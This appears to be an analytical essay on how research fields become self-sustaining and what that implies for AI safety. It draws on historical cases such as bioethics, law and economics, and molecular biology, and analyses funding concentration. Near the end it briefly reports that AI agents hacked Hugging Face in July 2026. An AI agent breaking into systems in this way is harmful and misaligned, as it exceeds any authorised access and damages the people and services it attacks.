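A separate study of technologies found a similar waiting time. In *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, Bento and Wilson (2016) found that 16 energy technologies went through an average of 22 years of experiment before they were ready for widespread commercial use. They also cite earlier research in which 30 American product innovations took an average of 30 years to go from invention to commercialisation. However, a technology that is ready for the market is different from a research field that can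 fund itself. Some of Bento and Wilson's measures work only for technologies that have gone through a full life cycle, so their sample also has too few failures.

### Where AI safety falls on the curve

The table shows where AI safety falls on the curve for each possible starting date, assuming the field was not yet self-sustaining at the end of 2026.

| Start of AI safety | Age in 2026 | Share of the ten fields established by that age | What happened to the fields still waiting at that age |
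|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 26 | 70% | One of three became established, at 63 years |
| 2005 | 21 | 50% | Two of five became established by year 26, and one at 63 years |
| 2016 | 10 | 10% | Six of nine became established by year 26, and one at 63 years |

Counting from 2016, AI safety would be self-sustaining by 2042 if it followed the pattern of six of the nine fields. Counting from 2000, the curve implies it has no chance of becoming self-sustaining until 2063. This result is absurd, and it comes from having only three fields left to learn from.

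The middle row best fits Snodin and Kinniment's definition. They counted from when someone first worked on the technology, even if that was one person with no institute or grant. The closest match for AI safety is about 2005, when MIRI turned to the dangers of advanced AI. If we counted from 2016 instead, we would also have to use later start dates for most of the ten fields, which would shorten their waiting times.

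AI safety could also count as self-sustaining already, by the milestones used for other fields. If a workshop was enough for AI in 1956, the Puerto Rico conference in 2015 might be enough for AI safety, ten years after the field began. If the milestone is a government commitment, as with quantum computing, a better date is 2023, when Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute. But a self-sustaining field should be able to survive the loss of its largest funders, and neither event shows that AI safety could.

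AI safety also may not belong in this class, because people in the ten fields were all trying to build a technology, while people in AI safety mostly try to make someone else's technology safe.

### What was in place when fields became self-sustaining

Besides the dates, the pair recorded which of 29 factors were present in each field in each year, usually from 1920 to 2020. The factors include a prestigious advocate, a high-profile paper, commercial products and competition between countries.

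A field's factor count is the number of factors present in a given year. Fields with fewer than about 13 factors were very unlikely to be self-sustaining, and those with 19 or more very likely were. This is little evidence that the count can predict whether a field will become self-sustaining, because a field that is already thriving will naturally have more of the factors. Three of them, including a network of at least about five researchers in regular contact, are present almost by definition in any self-sustaining field.

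A better test uses the count in one year to predict whether a field will become established in the next, excluding fields that are already established. Snodin found a positive relationship here too, but it was much noisier because the data include only eight establishment years. He tentatively suggests that a field is unlikely to become established next year if its count is below 13, and may be quite likely to if its count is above 20. He is much less confident about a field that has had a high count for a long time without becoming established.

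Several factors were usually absent 20 years before establishment and present by the time it happened, in at least six of the eight fields:

- funding that tolerates a high risk of failure
- practical designs, practical work and early prototypes
- a network of researchers
- a high-profile paper
- a sense that the technology was possible and would matter
- powerful people who wanted it

Many fields still lacked a prestigious advocate, commercial products, international competition or an idea that easily captures the imagination when they became established. Governments didn't always consider the technology important either. So a field can become self-sustaining without these things, but they may still help. Snodin suspects that some of them are harder to achieve.

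Both of the unestablished fields lacked early prototypes and faced pushback from mainstream scientists, while all eight established fields had prototypes and no such pushback when they became established. With 29 factors and only ten fields, we should expect some factors to match that split by luck. If a factor is present in exactly eight of the ten fields, there is a 1 in 45 chance that the two without it are the unestablished ones. If ten of the factors were like that and unrelated to one another, there would be a 20% chance that at least one matched the split, but only a 2% chance that two did. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for both patterns. The choice of fields is a better explanation, because someone looking for failures among futurist projects will tend to find very ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists doubt.

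The factors also overlap, which is the redundancy Franklin warned about. Designs, prototypes and practical work tended to appear together, with correlations of roughly 0.76 to 0.88. Networks, risk-tolerant funding and the sense of possibility also tended to appear together, so a field that gains these six factors in a few years may have made only two kinds of progress.

A more serious problem is that the same person judged both the factors and the establishment year for each field. Kinniment did this for eight fields and Snodin for two. Someone who has just recorded four factors appearing in 1996 may be drawn to 1996 as the establishment year, even without noticing. Snodin checked for this bias by testing how well the factor count in other years, up to 30 before or after, predicted the establishment year. The fit was suspiciously good for the count from the establishment year itself. A real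 breakthrough could produce the same result by changing many things at once, as the discovery of a code-breaking algorithm did for quantum computing, but Snodin was not fully reassured.

He also dropped three fields at random, resampled the ten fields, and shifted the establishment years by random amounts, typically about three years. The relationship between factor count and establishment kept its general shape each time, so it doesn't depend on one field or on exact dates. But these checks can't correct a bias that affects every field in the same direction. One remedy would be to have one person score the factors and another choose the dates without seeing the scores.

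### Fields as epidemics

Snodin and Kinniment originally hoped to replace their own judgement with a measurement, such as a field's number of papers, but couldn't find a rule that worked. Other researchers have had more success by measuring different outcomes. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, modelled the number of authors in a field as if a new idea were an infection. They divided researchers into four groups:

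- S, the susceptible, who might take up the idea
- E, the exposed, who have met it and are learning to use it
- I, the infected, who are publishing on it
- R, the recovered, who have stopped

If N is the total, and we leave out a term for repeated contacts that made little difference in most fields, the model is

dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE

dI/dt = κE − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here Λ is the rate at which new potential recruits arrive, and β measures how effectively active authors pass on the idea. The average apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years, and the average author stays active for 1/γ years. The ratio β/γ is the reproductive number, the average number of people one active author recruits when nearly everyone is still a potential recruit.

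The team fitted the model to six fields: cosmological inflation, cosmic strings, prions, H5N1 bird flu, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. The estimated apprenticeships lasted 1.4 to 5 years, about the time it takes to train a doctoral student or postdoc. Reproductive numbers ranged from about 2 to 64, much higher than for most diseases, mainly because researchers can keep passing on an idea for years.

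The need for apprenticeship may slow a field's growth even when money is available. A field can avoid some of this delay if people in neighbouring fields already have the skills. In the fitted model, carbon nanotube research started with about 500 exposed researchers, many of whom had worked on similar forms of carbon, while none of the other five fields started with more than six. AI safety can also recruit from machine learning, which may help explain why the number of its conference papers has grown faster than the staff of its own organisations.

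The model fits all six author counts closely, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. The model has up to nine adjustable numbers for each field, including the starting sizes of the four groups, and each curve is a running total of authors that can only go up. Quantum computing grew very slowly for more than 20 years and then grew quickly, and the model matched this only when the team let the supply of potential recruits start growing in 1990. Someone using the model in 1985 could not have known that date.

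Quantum computing is also among Snodin and Kinniment's ten fields, so its judged date can be compared with publication data. Bettencourt and colleagues compared the number of new papers each year with the number of new authors. Until about 1994 the two rose in proportion, but after that papers rose faster than authors. Kinniment put the field's establishment in 1996, a year or two after this shift. This single match is weak evidence that at least some of the judged dates correspond to changes that others can measure.

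A related measure uses the links between authors who have written papers together. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, found that the number of links usually grows faster than the number of authors:

links = A × (authors)^α

If α is 1, the average number of links per author stays the same as the field grows. For quantum computing α was 1.21, so each time the field doubled in size, the average number of links per author rose by about 16%. As collaboration becomes denser, small separate groups merge until most authors belong to a single connected network. Bettencourt and Kaiser interpret this as the point when researchers start to share concepts and methods.

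*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) also includes a famous failure, cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear fusion at around room temperature. Cold fusion had 1,637 authors and 871 publications, but its α was 0.99 and its groups of co-authors never merged into one network. Quantum computing made this transition with only 171 authors. Across nine fields, the number of authors at the transition ranged from 18 for H5N1 influenza to 6,285 for sustainability science. No particular headcount marks the transition, so AI safety's 1,100 full-time equivalents don't show whether it has happened. A co-authorship network of AI safety papers might, although a merged network is probably necessary but not sufficient for a successful field, and cold fusion is the only clear failure in the data.

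A larger sample can still leave out fields that failed. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, started with 175 subject categories on arXiv, a preprint repository, but modelled only 72. They required at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and at least three years of data on either side of that peak. These criteria excluded any field that disappeared after six years or was still growing when the data ended in 2018.

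The share of all preprints in each of the 72 fields rose fairly quickly to a peak and then declined more slowly. Because the repository doubled in size about every six years, a field could lose share while still publishing more papers each year. But some established fields do lose their support. Snodin thought one could argue that AI stopped being self-sustaining sometime between 1960 and 2000, after passing his and Kinniment's test in 1956.

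## Does it matter whether a field was deliberately built, and who paid for it?

We can't tell from Snodin and Kinniment's waiting times why the ten fields grew, and the reason affects how we can use those times. If a foundation made a field grow by paying for professorships and conferences, another foundation could try the same thing for AI safety. If the field grew because of a war or a scandal, AI safety's supporters might have to wait for a similar event. Whether a field was deliberately built is a separate question from whether its money came from a few large funders or many small ones, because popular movements can follow a plan and rich donors can succeed by luck. People often confuse the two questions because they imagine either a rich donor with a plan or a spontaneous popular movement.

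Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, considered both questions for several fields and movements. His accounts suggest roughly this arrangement for six of them:

| | A few large funders | Many small donors |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly deliberate field-building | Law and economics; geriatrics | Animal advocacy |
| Outside events mattered a lot | Bioethics; neoliberalism | Environmentalism |

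Since every box has something in it, these are separate features.

Muehlhauser researched these cases for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was already funding AI safety and is now called Coefficient Giving. He chose them partly for their similarity to AI safety as it looked in mid-2016, and partly because useful histories of them existed. The sample is therefore skewed towards small, young fields that donors were trying to enlarge. We can't use it to estimate how common such fields are, and it may be a better comparison for AI safety in 2016 than for AI safety today.

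He also looked for candidates in sources such as *The Almanac of American Philanthropy* and an earlier collection of philanthropic success stories. Such books rarely include donors who spent money on a field that went nowhere. His conclusion that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships and new research centres, "often work" therefore tells us that they are common in successful fields, but not how often they fail. He did include cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, two fields that stayed small although philanthropists kept them going. He investigated only bioethics fairly thoroughly, and he warns that his impressions of the other cases are more likely to be wrong.

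### Bioethics

Until the 1960s Americans mostly left medical ethics to doctors. Then new treatments such as heart transplants raised unfamiliar moral questions. There were also scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Most doctors saw ethical analysis as a distraction from practising medicine. Theologians and philosophers began to work on medical ethics full time, and called themselves bioethicists.

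Philanthropists paid for much of the early work in bioethics. Rockefeller money helped start the Hastings Center in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were available. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and thinks they probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics.

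Medical ethics spread quickly through medical schools and hospitals. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject, but 84% of schools did by 1984. A 1983 survey found ethics committees in only 4.3% of hospitals. A presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set them up and published a model law for doing so, and by 1985 60% of hospitals had one.

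The most useful evidence about the cause comes from Europe. Baker, a historian of medical ethics whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that European hospitals had the same new treatments and moral problems. But the British and Dutch medical societies kept their authority over medical ethics and dealt directly with their governments on issues such as euthanasia, and bioethicists there became second-tier authorities. In the United States, the American Medical Association had left ethics to each doctor's conscience since 1903, so organised medicine had no position to negotiate from.

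If Baker is right, new technology was not enough to produce a powerful profession of bioethicists. The existing authorities also had to leave a gap for it to fill. Comparing Britain and America can't isolate the effect of that gap, because American bioethicists had the backing of foundations and federal agencies too. Still, the comparison gives some reason to question whether AI safety will grow as American bioethics did. The frontier labs employ safety teams and publish their own safety policies, which makes them look more like the British medical societies than the American one.

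### Law and economics

Law and economics, which studies legal rules by their economic effects, is the best example of a field that people built on purpose. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, with help from a conservative fund. Much of its later success came from Henry Manne, a law professor who raised money for seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to other law professors. He then did the same for federal judges, 40% of whom had attended by 1990. Another of his programmes helped economics students get law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows found academic jobs.

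In the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began paying for programmes at elite law schools, inspired by Manne's law and economics centre in Miami. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools wanted to keep up, and eight more got Olin programmes between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on law and economics from 1985 to 1989.

No particular crisis seems to explain this growth, but the field had an unusual supply of easy problems. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered articles that went from idea to acceptance by a major law review in only four days. Seminars like Manne's would probably do less for a field where most of the newcomers' first ideas fail.

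The rest of the conservative legal movement is informative because it failed before it succeeded. Its early public-interest law firms each covered a region and depended on local businessmen, who tended to abandon free-market principles when government intervention helped their companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised nearly the whole effort. He wanted donors to organise by issue rather than region, rely less on business, and compete over ideas in universities. Many conservative foundations moved their money accordingly. Newer firms such as the Institute for Justice later won important Supreme Court cases, while the older firms had a far weaker record despite receiving millions of dollars.

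Here the movement and many of its patrons stayed the same while the strategy changed, so the strategy probably mattered. It wasn't the only change, though, because Ronald Reagan appointed many conservative judges in the same decade. The episode also suggests how the number of funders can matter. Redirecting a movement funded by small cheques from 100,000 members would be very difficult, but a few foundations can all read one report and do it within several years. They can also all make the same mistake, as these foundations had done before Horowitz.

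American geriatrics already had journals, textbooks and professional societies when the John A. Hartford Foundation decided to concentrate on it in the early 1980s. By 2012 the foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Some of the projects were disappointing, but many worked well, and Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without the grants. They came to several times what bioethics received, even after adjusting for inflation. Yet they enlarged a specialty rather than transforming a profession, so the amount of money is evidently a poor guide to the size of the effect.

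### Neoliberalism

Neoliberalism, the movement for free trade, deregulation and limited government, depended on both preparation and outside events. Twenty-six thinkers met in 1938 to discuss how to revive economic liberalism. Friedrich Hayek, one of the movement's leaders, founded the Mont Pèlerin Society in 1947 and persuaded supporters to spend decades winning over academics, journalists and think tanks instead of pursuing quick political victories. For most of that time, governments in Britain and the United States were moving away from the movement's aims.

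In the 1970s both countries suffered high inflation and high unemployment together, and the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates collapsed. Many people blamed Keynesian economics. The neoliberals had a worked-out alternative and many sympathisers in universities and government. By 1980, 42 years after the first meeting, their economic outlook had become dominant in both countries.

Neoliberalism's 42-year wait mostly reflects when the crisis came, so it doesn't belong in a table of waiting times next to genetic circuits and clean meat. If the crisis had come in 1955, the wait might have been 17 years, or the movement might not have been ready and some other group might have benefited. Anyone using neoliberalism to forecast AI safety therefore also needs to forecast how soon a crisis might make governments look for new ideas about AI.

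Muehlhauser thinks the biggest single reason for the movement's success may be that large companies and their owners could expect to gain from its policies and could afford to promote them. He doubts that the same strategy would work as well for ideas without such supporters. In AI safety, nearly everyone would gain from avoiding a catastrophe, but no company would gain much more than its competitors, so none has a strong commercial reason to pay for research on preventing one. Companies have, however, been happy to pay for safety research that improves their products, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

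### Movements with many small donors

American environmentalism grew rapidly without a central plan. From 1965 to 1970, the share of Americans who chose air and water pollution as a problem needing more government attention rose from 17% to 53%. The movement had two full-time lobbyists in 1969. By 1975 its 12 leading organisations employed 40, and by 1985 there were 88. Growth therefore slowed from about 65% a year to about 8% a year. At the earlier rate, there would have been almost 5,900 lobbyists by 1985.

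Foundations gave seed money to nearly every environmental organisation that started in the 1960s and early 1970s, but the biggest organisations get most of their support from individuals and smaller donors. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985, or about 11% a year. Major philanthropists helped with very few of the roughly 12,000 local events that people organised for the first Earth Day in 1970.

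Some of the environmental movement's achievements were close to accidents. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 made federal agencies assess the environmental effects of their major projects. Senator Henry Jackson came up with the bill, and the big environmental organisations had almost nothing to do with it. Environmentalists noticed only later that they could sue agencies for failing to produce the assessments. These lawsuits became one of their most important tools, but a plan written in 1965 for growing the movement could hardly have included them.

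Animal advocacy also relied on members and small donors for most of its history, but deliberate campaigns explain more of its success. Having many donors didn't guarantee steady growth, and the movement declined in the first half of the 20th century, probably in part because of the two world wars.

It also shows that advocates can create the events that help them. In 2008 the Humane Society of the United States secretly filmed dairy cows being mistreated at a slaughterhouse. The largest meat recall in American history followed, and the Department of Agriculture's enforcement actions rose from about 5 a year to about 100. A historian who saw only the recall would probably classify it as an outside event.

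The movement's funding has since changed. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) says that, by most estimates, Coefficient Giving is now the world's largest funder of work against factory farming. A field can therefore belong in a different box of the table now than it did for most of its history.

### Did Rockefeller money create molecular biology?

Most of these judgements about what was deliberate rest on a quick reading of a few histories. Molecular biology is a better test of whether we can make such judgements, because historians have studied its main early funder closely and still disagree.

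In the 1920s the Rockefeller philanthropies mostly gave universities money for buildings and endowments. One of their boards granted $16 million for the natural sciences from 1923 to 1929, of which only 1.6% went directly to research. Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division from 1932, instead selected projects according to an elaborate plan for applying physics and chemistry to biology, and looked for scientists who could carry them out, as Kohler describes in *The Management of Science*. In 1938 Weaver named the field molecular biology. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with establishing the field "almost singlehandedly".

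The historian Pnina Abir-Am attacked this view in 1982. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología molecular revisada* (García Deister, 2011) reviews the dispute. Abir-Am accepted that the foundation was one of the steadiest funders between 1930 and 1960 and had sped up the use of physical techniques in biology. But she denied that this made it important to the emergence of molecular biology as a discipline in the 1960s. Four historians published replies, including Edward Yoxen, who thought the foundation had shaped the field by selecting its problems, experimental systems and methods. Kohler later argued that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines.

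García Deister also warns that hindsight can make the foundation's plan seem more specific than it may have been, because we already know which discoveries turned out to matter. For example, in 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod published the operon model, which explains how bacteria switch a group of genes on and off. The model looks like a success for the plan if we assume that gene regulation was one of the fundamental problems the foundation had set out to solve.

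Molecular biology also had many causes besides the Rockefeller Foundation. Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, calls philanthropic institutions vital in the early days, but also describes the scientists who fled the Nazis, the new instruments, and the European governments that founded institutes in the 1960s. These causes are hard to separate from the foundation, which helped many refugees settle and gave Max Delbrück, one of the field's leading founders, the fellowship that brought him to California. Greslehner (2023), in *“Molecular Biology”—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?*, concludes that the field had many origins and was not a planned merger of older disciplines. Some of its recruits were physicists whom the atomic bomb had put off physics.

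By 1951 federal funding had replaced the Rockefeller Foundation's as the main support for basic medical research, according to *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a short history from the science policy centre CSPO. Weaver then presented a plan to spend the foundation's money on other things, two years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA. Rockefeller therefore paid for much of the field's early growth if the field began in the 1930s, but had moved on long before the 1960s, when Abir-Am says it began.

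Nobody in this dispute seems to deny that Rockefeller money sped up molecular biology. But we can't observe what would have happened without it, and open archives haven't settled whether the field would have existed. "Deliberately built" is therefore a poor structural feature if it means that the builders caused the field's growth, because we can't judge that without knowing how the field turned out, and perhaps not even then. Better questions, which people could have answered in 1940, are whether someone had written a plan to create the field and was paying for it by, say, its tenth year, and what share of its researchers depended on that money.

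### Funding that tolerates failure

One of the 29 factors that Snodin and Kinniment recorded was risk-tolerant funding, which they defined as more than $1 million a year, in 1990 prices, from sources that accept a fair chance of failure. Snodin reports that all eight established fields had this funding before they became self-sustaining. But some had it for more than ten years before then, and the two unestablished fields had also had it for a decade or more.

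All ten fields had risk-tolerant funding, and eight succeeded. The success rate among fields with such funding is therefore the same as the rate for the whole group, so within this group the funding is irrelevant in Salmon's sense. It may still be necessary for success, but a self-sustaining field has such funding almost by definition, so its presence in all eight successful fields is little evidence that it is necessary.

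AI safety long ago passed this threshold of about $2 million a year in recent prices. Coefficient Giving alone gave AI safety about 200 times that in 2025. So AI safety doesn't lack this level of funding, which the established fields had, but we can't use the finding to predict what hundreds of millions of dollars will do.

Most of the risk-tolerant money in the ten fields came from governments, and outside events often prompted them to spend it. In 1951, for example, a false report of controlled fusion made several countries think they were already in a race, and they rapidly expanded their research. Snodin noticed that there was military or strategic interest behind the fields with the most ambitious goals (AI, fusion and quantum computing). The fields that one or two determined people kept going for years, such as clean meat and DNA nanotechnology, were comparatively small.

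Clean meat also had trouble with a dominant funder. The Dutch government, a major source of money for many years, had cut its support by 2010, and the pair thought the field could still have faded into obscurity then. Startups had begun to appear by 2013, the year the pair chose for the field's establishment.

### Who pays for AI safety?

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they are likely to give in 2026. These are the largest:

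| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Total | $535 million | $1,750 million |
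| Coefficient's share | 75% | 57% |

Adding the smaller funders would lower Coefficient's share by less than three percentage points in either year. Many of the figures are best guesses. The 2026 figure for Longview comes from doubling its first six months, and some money may be counted twice because one funder gives to another. The estimates also leave out government funding and what companies spend on their own safety staff.

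These sums are much larger than those in the earlier cases. The $10–20 million for bioethics, multiplied by six to allow for inflation, is less than three months of AI safety's philanthropic funding in 2025. This is another reason to doubt that money was the reason bioethics grew so fast.

A funder's share of a field's money is only a rough measure of how much the field depends on that funder. Lewars proposes a more direct test, based on whether anyone else could become an organisation's majority funder if its main one left. He thinks the answer is no for many of the organisations Coefficient supports. He acknowledges that he stands to gain if donors spread their money around, since he runs an advisory firm for large donors and manages a fund. But the table supports his view for 2025, when all the other listed funders together gave about a third as much as Coefficient. In 2026 they might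 be able to replace a large part of its grants, though certainly not all.

We shouldn't use today's concentrated funding to predict whether AI safety will become self-sustaining, because a self-sustaining field is by definition one that doesn't depend on a few funders. We can instead ask how fields that began with a few large funders stopped needing them. In bioethics and in law and economics, other institutions started paying the salaries. Medical schools began to require ethics courses and so needed people to teach them, and in 1988 the body that accredits hospitals began to require ethics committees or an equivalent. Law schools hired the economists' students. For AI safety, the counterpart might be a law requiring independent testing of models, or a large number of permanent university posts.

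More donors are another possible route, and many are probably coming. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that fortunes made from Anthropic and OpenAI will create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would provide about $37 billion a year for all causes, and AI safety would get an unknown share.

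However, even a large number of these donors would not be fully independent of one another. TNW, a technology news site, argues that independent scrutiny of the frontier labs is coming to depend on the labs' own valuations. If 20 foundations all hold shares in the same two companies, a crash in AI stocks would hurt them all at once. The conservative law firms had a related problem with their businessmen, who supported the principles less once they became expensive. Donors with AI fortunes may be more committed, since some joined these companies because they worried about safety. But nobody has yet seen how they behave when a proposed regulation would cost them much of their wealth.

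The field may also grow more slowly than its funding. The table implies that philanthropic funding will more than triple in a year, while the number of technical staff at safety organisations has been growing by around 21% a year. New researchers need apprenticeships, and grantmakers need staff who can judge proposals. Lewars doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving from one year to the next.

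### Has AI safety changed class?

AI safety's papers depend much less on these funders than its organisations do. The 2026 classification of conference papers included a full-text search for links to a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, only about 5% of all the safety papers since 2019, and the next philanthropic funder in 10.

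In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to something on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available had one, or 16%. Linked papers increased 30-fold, while papers with no link increased 200-fold, from 4 to 804. Nine papers are too few to give a reliable starting share. The search probably missed around 10% of the links to organisations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to 17 or 18%. The list includes the frontier labs, so the share of papers with a link to philanthropy must be smaller.

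A missing link doesn't show that field-building had no influence, though. Someone might become interested in safety through a donor-funded fellowship, start a doctorate, and three years later publish a paper that thanks only the university. Others may work on a problem because a funded group made it respectable. The dispute over Rockefeller's influence involves the same difficulty, and historians may well still disagree in 40 years about how much credit Open Philanthropy deserves.

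The obvious outside event is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Most papers for the 2023 conferences were already under way by then or had to be finished within months, so we should not expect to see its full effect until 2024. The number of safety papers more than tripled that year, the largest proportional increase in the count.

Safety papers grew by 75% a year from 2019 to 2022. At that rate, there would have been 256 in 2025. If we start from 2020 instead, because the 2019 count was tiny, the growth rate is 36% and the forecast is about 120. The actual number was 744, roughly three to six times as many. ChatGPT doesn't explain the whole difference, because the conferences more than doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, and later models and earlier grants must also have contributed. But it is hard to see how grants to a few dozen organisations could have produced most of it.

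Staff numbers at those organisations did not make a comparable jump. They grew at close to their long-run rate between 2022 and 2025, although McAleese's method would hide a sudden expansion of existing groups. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its foundation, which had been funding AI safety, collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT came out. The two events presumably pushed headcount in opposite directions, so both may have mattered even though growth was steady.

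Like the slaughterhouse video, ChatGPT was partly the work of people inside the field. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers had helped to develop, though in this case they weren't trying to create a shock.

Preparation has probably affected how AI safety could respond to incidents. In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two organisations to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient had helped to start and had given $36 million the previous November. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for organisations like Redwood. The hack created demand for expertise, and earlier funding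 had made some of that expertise available, much as bioethicists were ready for the commissions of the 1970s.

In 2016 it made sense to compare AI safety with young fields that a few donors were trying to build. That comparison is still reasonable for its independent organisations, even if there will soon be more donors. It no longer fits the field's conference papers, because people outside the donor-funded groups now write most of them and would probably continue if Coefficient closed. We don't know who pays all these people, but a university, a company or an ordinary research grant probably supports many of them. A forecaster might therefore compare the organisations with bioethics in the mid-1970s, when it still depended on a few foundations and agencies, and the papers with molecular biology in the 1950s, after government money had overtaken Rockefeller's.

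## Does it matter if a field has no agreed paradigm?

Money can pay for more researchers, but it can't ensure that they can use one another's work. Thomas Kuhn thought that depended on whether they shared a paradigm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, he argued in a 1962 book that one function of a paradigm is to supply puzzles for scientists to solve. Like someone doing a crossword, a scientist working on one of these puzzles knows what kind of answer to look for and has a reasonable chance of finding it.

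Kuhn used "paradigm" in more than one sense. The broadest, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides scientists' daily work. This sense probably matters most for a field's growth, because values and goals determine what counts as a good result.

Kuhn's example of work without a paradigm was optics before Newton. Writers on light had no common beliefs, no standard methods and no standard set of facts to explain. Each felt forced to rebuild the field from its foundations. Kuhn had no doubt that these people were scientists, but he thought their combined work was something less than science.

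A field with no agreed paradigm will probably grow slowly, for practical reasons. Newcomers have no standard textbook, so they have to pick a school of thought and learn from its members. Funders and universities struggle to tell good work from bad, and a result that one group regards as a breakthrough may be useless to everyone else.

Adam Shimi, a researcher in AI alignment (the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people want), found that when he opened a new alignment post, his best clues to how it fitted into the field were the author's name and a few keywords. In complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, readers can place a paper without knowing who wrote it, because most results belong to a few familiar types.

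We have to be careful about which outcomes we predict from whether a field has a paradigm, because some outcomes are at least partly defined by having one. Snodin and Kinniment's definition of a self-sustaining field includes agreement on the main problems, and normal science means having a paradigm. But we can still ask whether a field without a paradigm attracts fewer people, publishes fewer papers or takes longer to solve its problem.

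### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that adding alignment researchers does little to bring a solution closer. Researchers "stack", in his sense, if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. He thought the people capable of leading alignment research didn't stack, because each new one pursued a new direction. He saw no synergy between the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and thought adding John Wentworth, Shimi or Vanessa Kosoy hadn't sped up the others. He thought assistants and good support might make one leader twice as fast, but he had tried and failed to get several leaders to pursue the same direction.

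Soares didn't think anyone was doing something wrong. There are many possible directions and few people with a promising intuition about any of them, so two of them will rarely have the same intuition. But he worried about how long this would take. In what he called a crappy toy model, every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years of work, so the solution would arrive 30 years after the first leader started, no matter how many others joined.

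A commenter pointed out that the result changes if the time is random. Suppose each approach takes 30 years on average, with the same chance of success in every year that it remains unfinished. The probability that one approach is still unfinished after t years is e^(−t/30). If n approaches are independent, the probability that all of them are unfinished is e^(−nt/30), so the average wait for the first success is

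30/n years

Five leaders who never speak to each other would take six years on average, exactly as if they had stacked perfectly. However, this model gives an approach the same chance of success in its first year as in its thirtieth, which is hard to believe. If no approach can succeed in its first m years, the average wait becomes

m + (30 − m)/n years

With m = 20, five leaders would need 22 years and a hundred would still need slightly more than 20. So the value of adding independent researchers depends mostly on how much of the work must be done in sequence. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of that for alignment.

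Both models also assume that every approach eventually works. If most approaches fail and nobody can tell in advance which ones will, adding researchers makes it more likely that someone is trying one that works. It also helps later researchers, who can read about the failures instead of repeating them. These benefits shrink if all the approaches share a mistaken assumption.

Researchers may also have failed to build on each other's work for a more ordinary reason. One commenter blamed the culture of the online forums where much of this work appeared. An academic journal will usually reject a paper that reinvents a known idea, even if the new version is slightly more elegant, so academics have to build on earlier work. People who post on a forum can invent their own terms and still win readers. If this explanation is right, the problem should shrink as more safety research goes through peer-reviewed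 conferences, even without a new theory of intelligence.

### Does a demanding field need 30 years?

Another commenter extended Soares's worry to whole fields, predicting that major, intellectually demanding ones usually need at least 30 to 40 years to become normal science. The commenter argued that a new field's founders have such compelling ideas that young researchers adopt them and only add details. It often takes another 20 to 30 years before a younger generation develops serious criticisms or finds common ground between the founders. The commenter knew of no group that had shortened this delay, and thought it was rooted in the social psychology of research.

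The comment put alignment's age at 10 to 15 years and concluded that it had at least another 25 to 35 years to go. That should be 15 to 30 years (30 to 40 minus 10 to 15), or roughly 2038 to 2053. Counting from 2005, when MIRI turned to the dangers of AI, gives 2035 to 2045.

The commenter didn't list any fields, so we can't check how they arrived at the claim. Part of the claim is also close to true by definition, because the comment describes a mature field as "multi-generational", and no field can have several generations of researchers until a generation has passed.

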